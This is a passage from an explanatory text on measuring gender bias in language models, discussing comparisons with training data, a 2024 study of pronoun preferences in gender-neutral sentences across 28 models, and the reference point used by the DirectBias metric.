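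Comparing a model with its training data shows how much bias the model adds, which helps a developer decide whether to change the data or the way the model is trained. However, a model that reproduces the bias in sexist training data counts as unbiased. The comparison also requires access to the training data, which is one reason Bommasani and Liang used GPT-2. They measured slightly less gender bias in 250,000 texts sampled from GPT-2 than in its training data, although its internal vectors showed more.

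In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) collected sentences in which no word is strongly linked to *she* or *he* in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither the *he* version nor the *she* version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. The 28 models tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of them preferred *he*.

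These results show that the models depart from equal shares, but not necessarily from their training data. Belem and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the distribution of its training text should have no preference in such sentences. But their word score, like the co-occurrence score, removes the effect of how common each pronoun is, while the probability of a sentence still includes it. If *he* outnumbers *she* in the Pile as heavily as in Wikipedia, a model that perfectly reproduced the Pile's distribution would often prefer *he* by more than 1.65 to 1 and fail the test.

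DirectBias uses zero association with the gender direction as its reference. This makes sense for software that compares vectors and should ignore gender, but it is harder to defend as a standard for stories. In the ideal case where projections match word counts, a zero means that an occupation has the same share of women as the whole text. In model B's stories, where 75% of the characters are women, *mechanic* would score zero only if 75% of the mechanics were women too.
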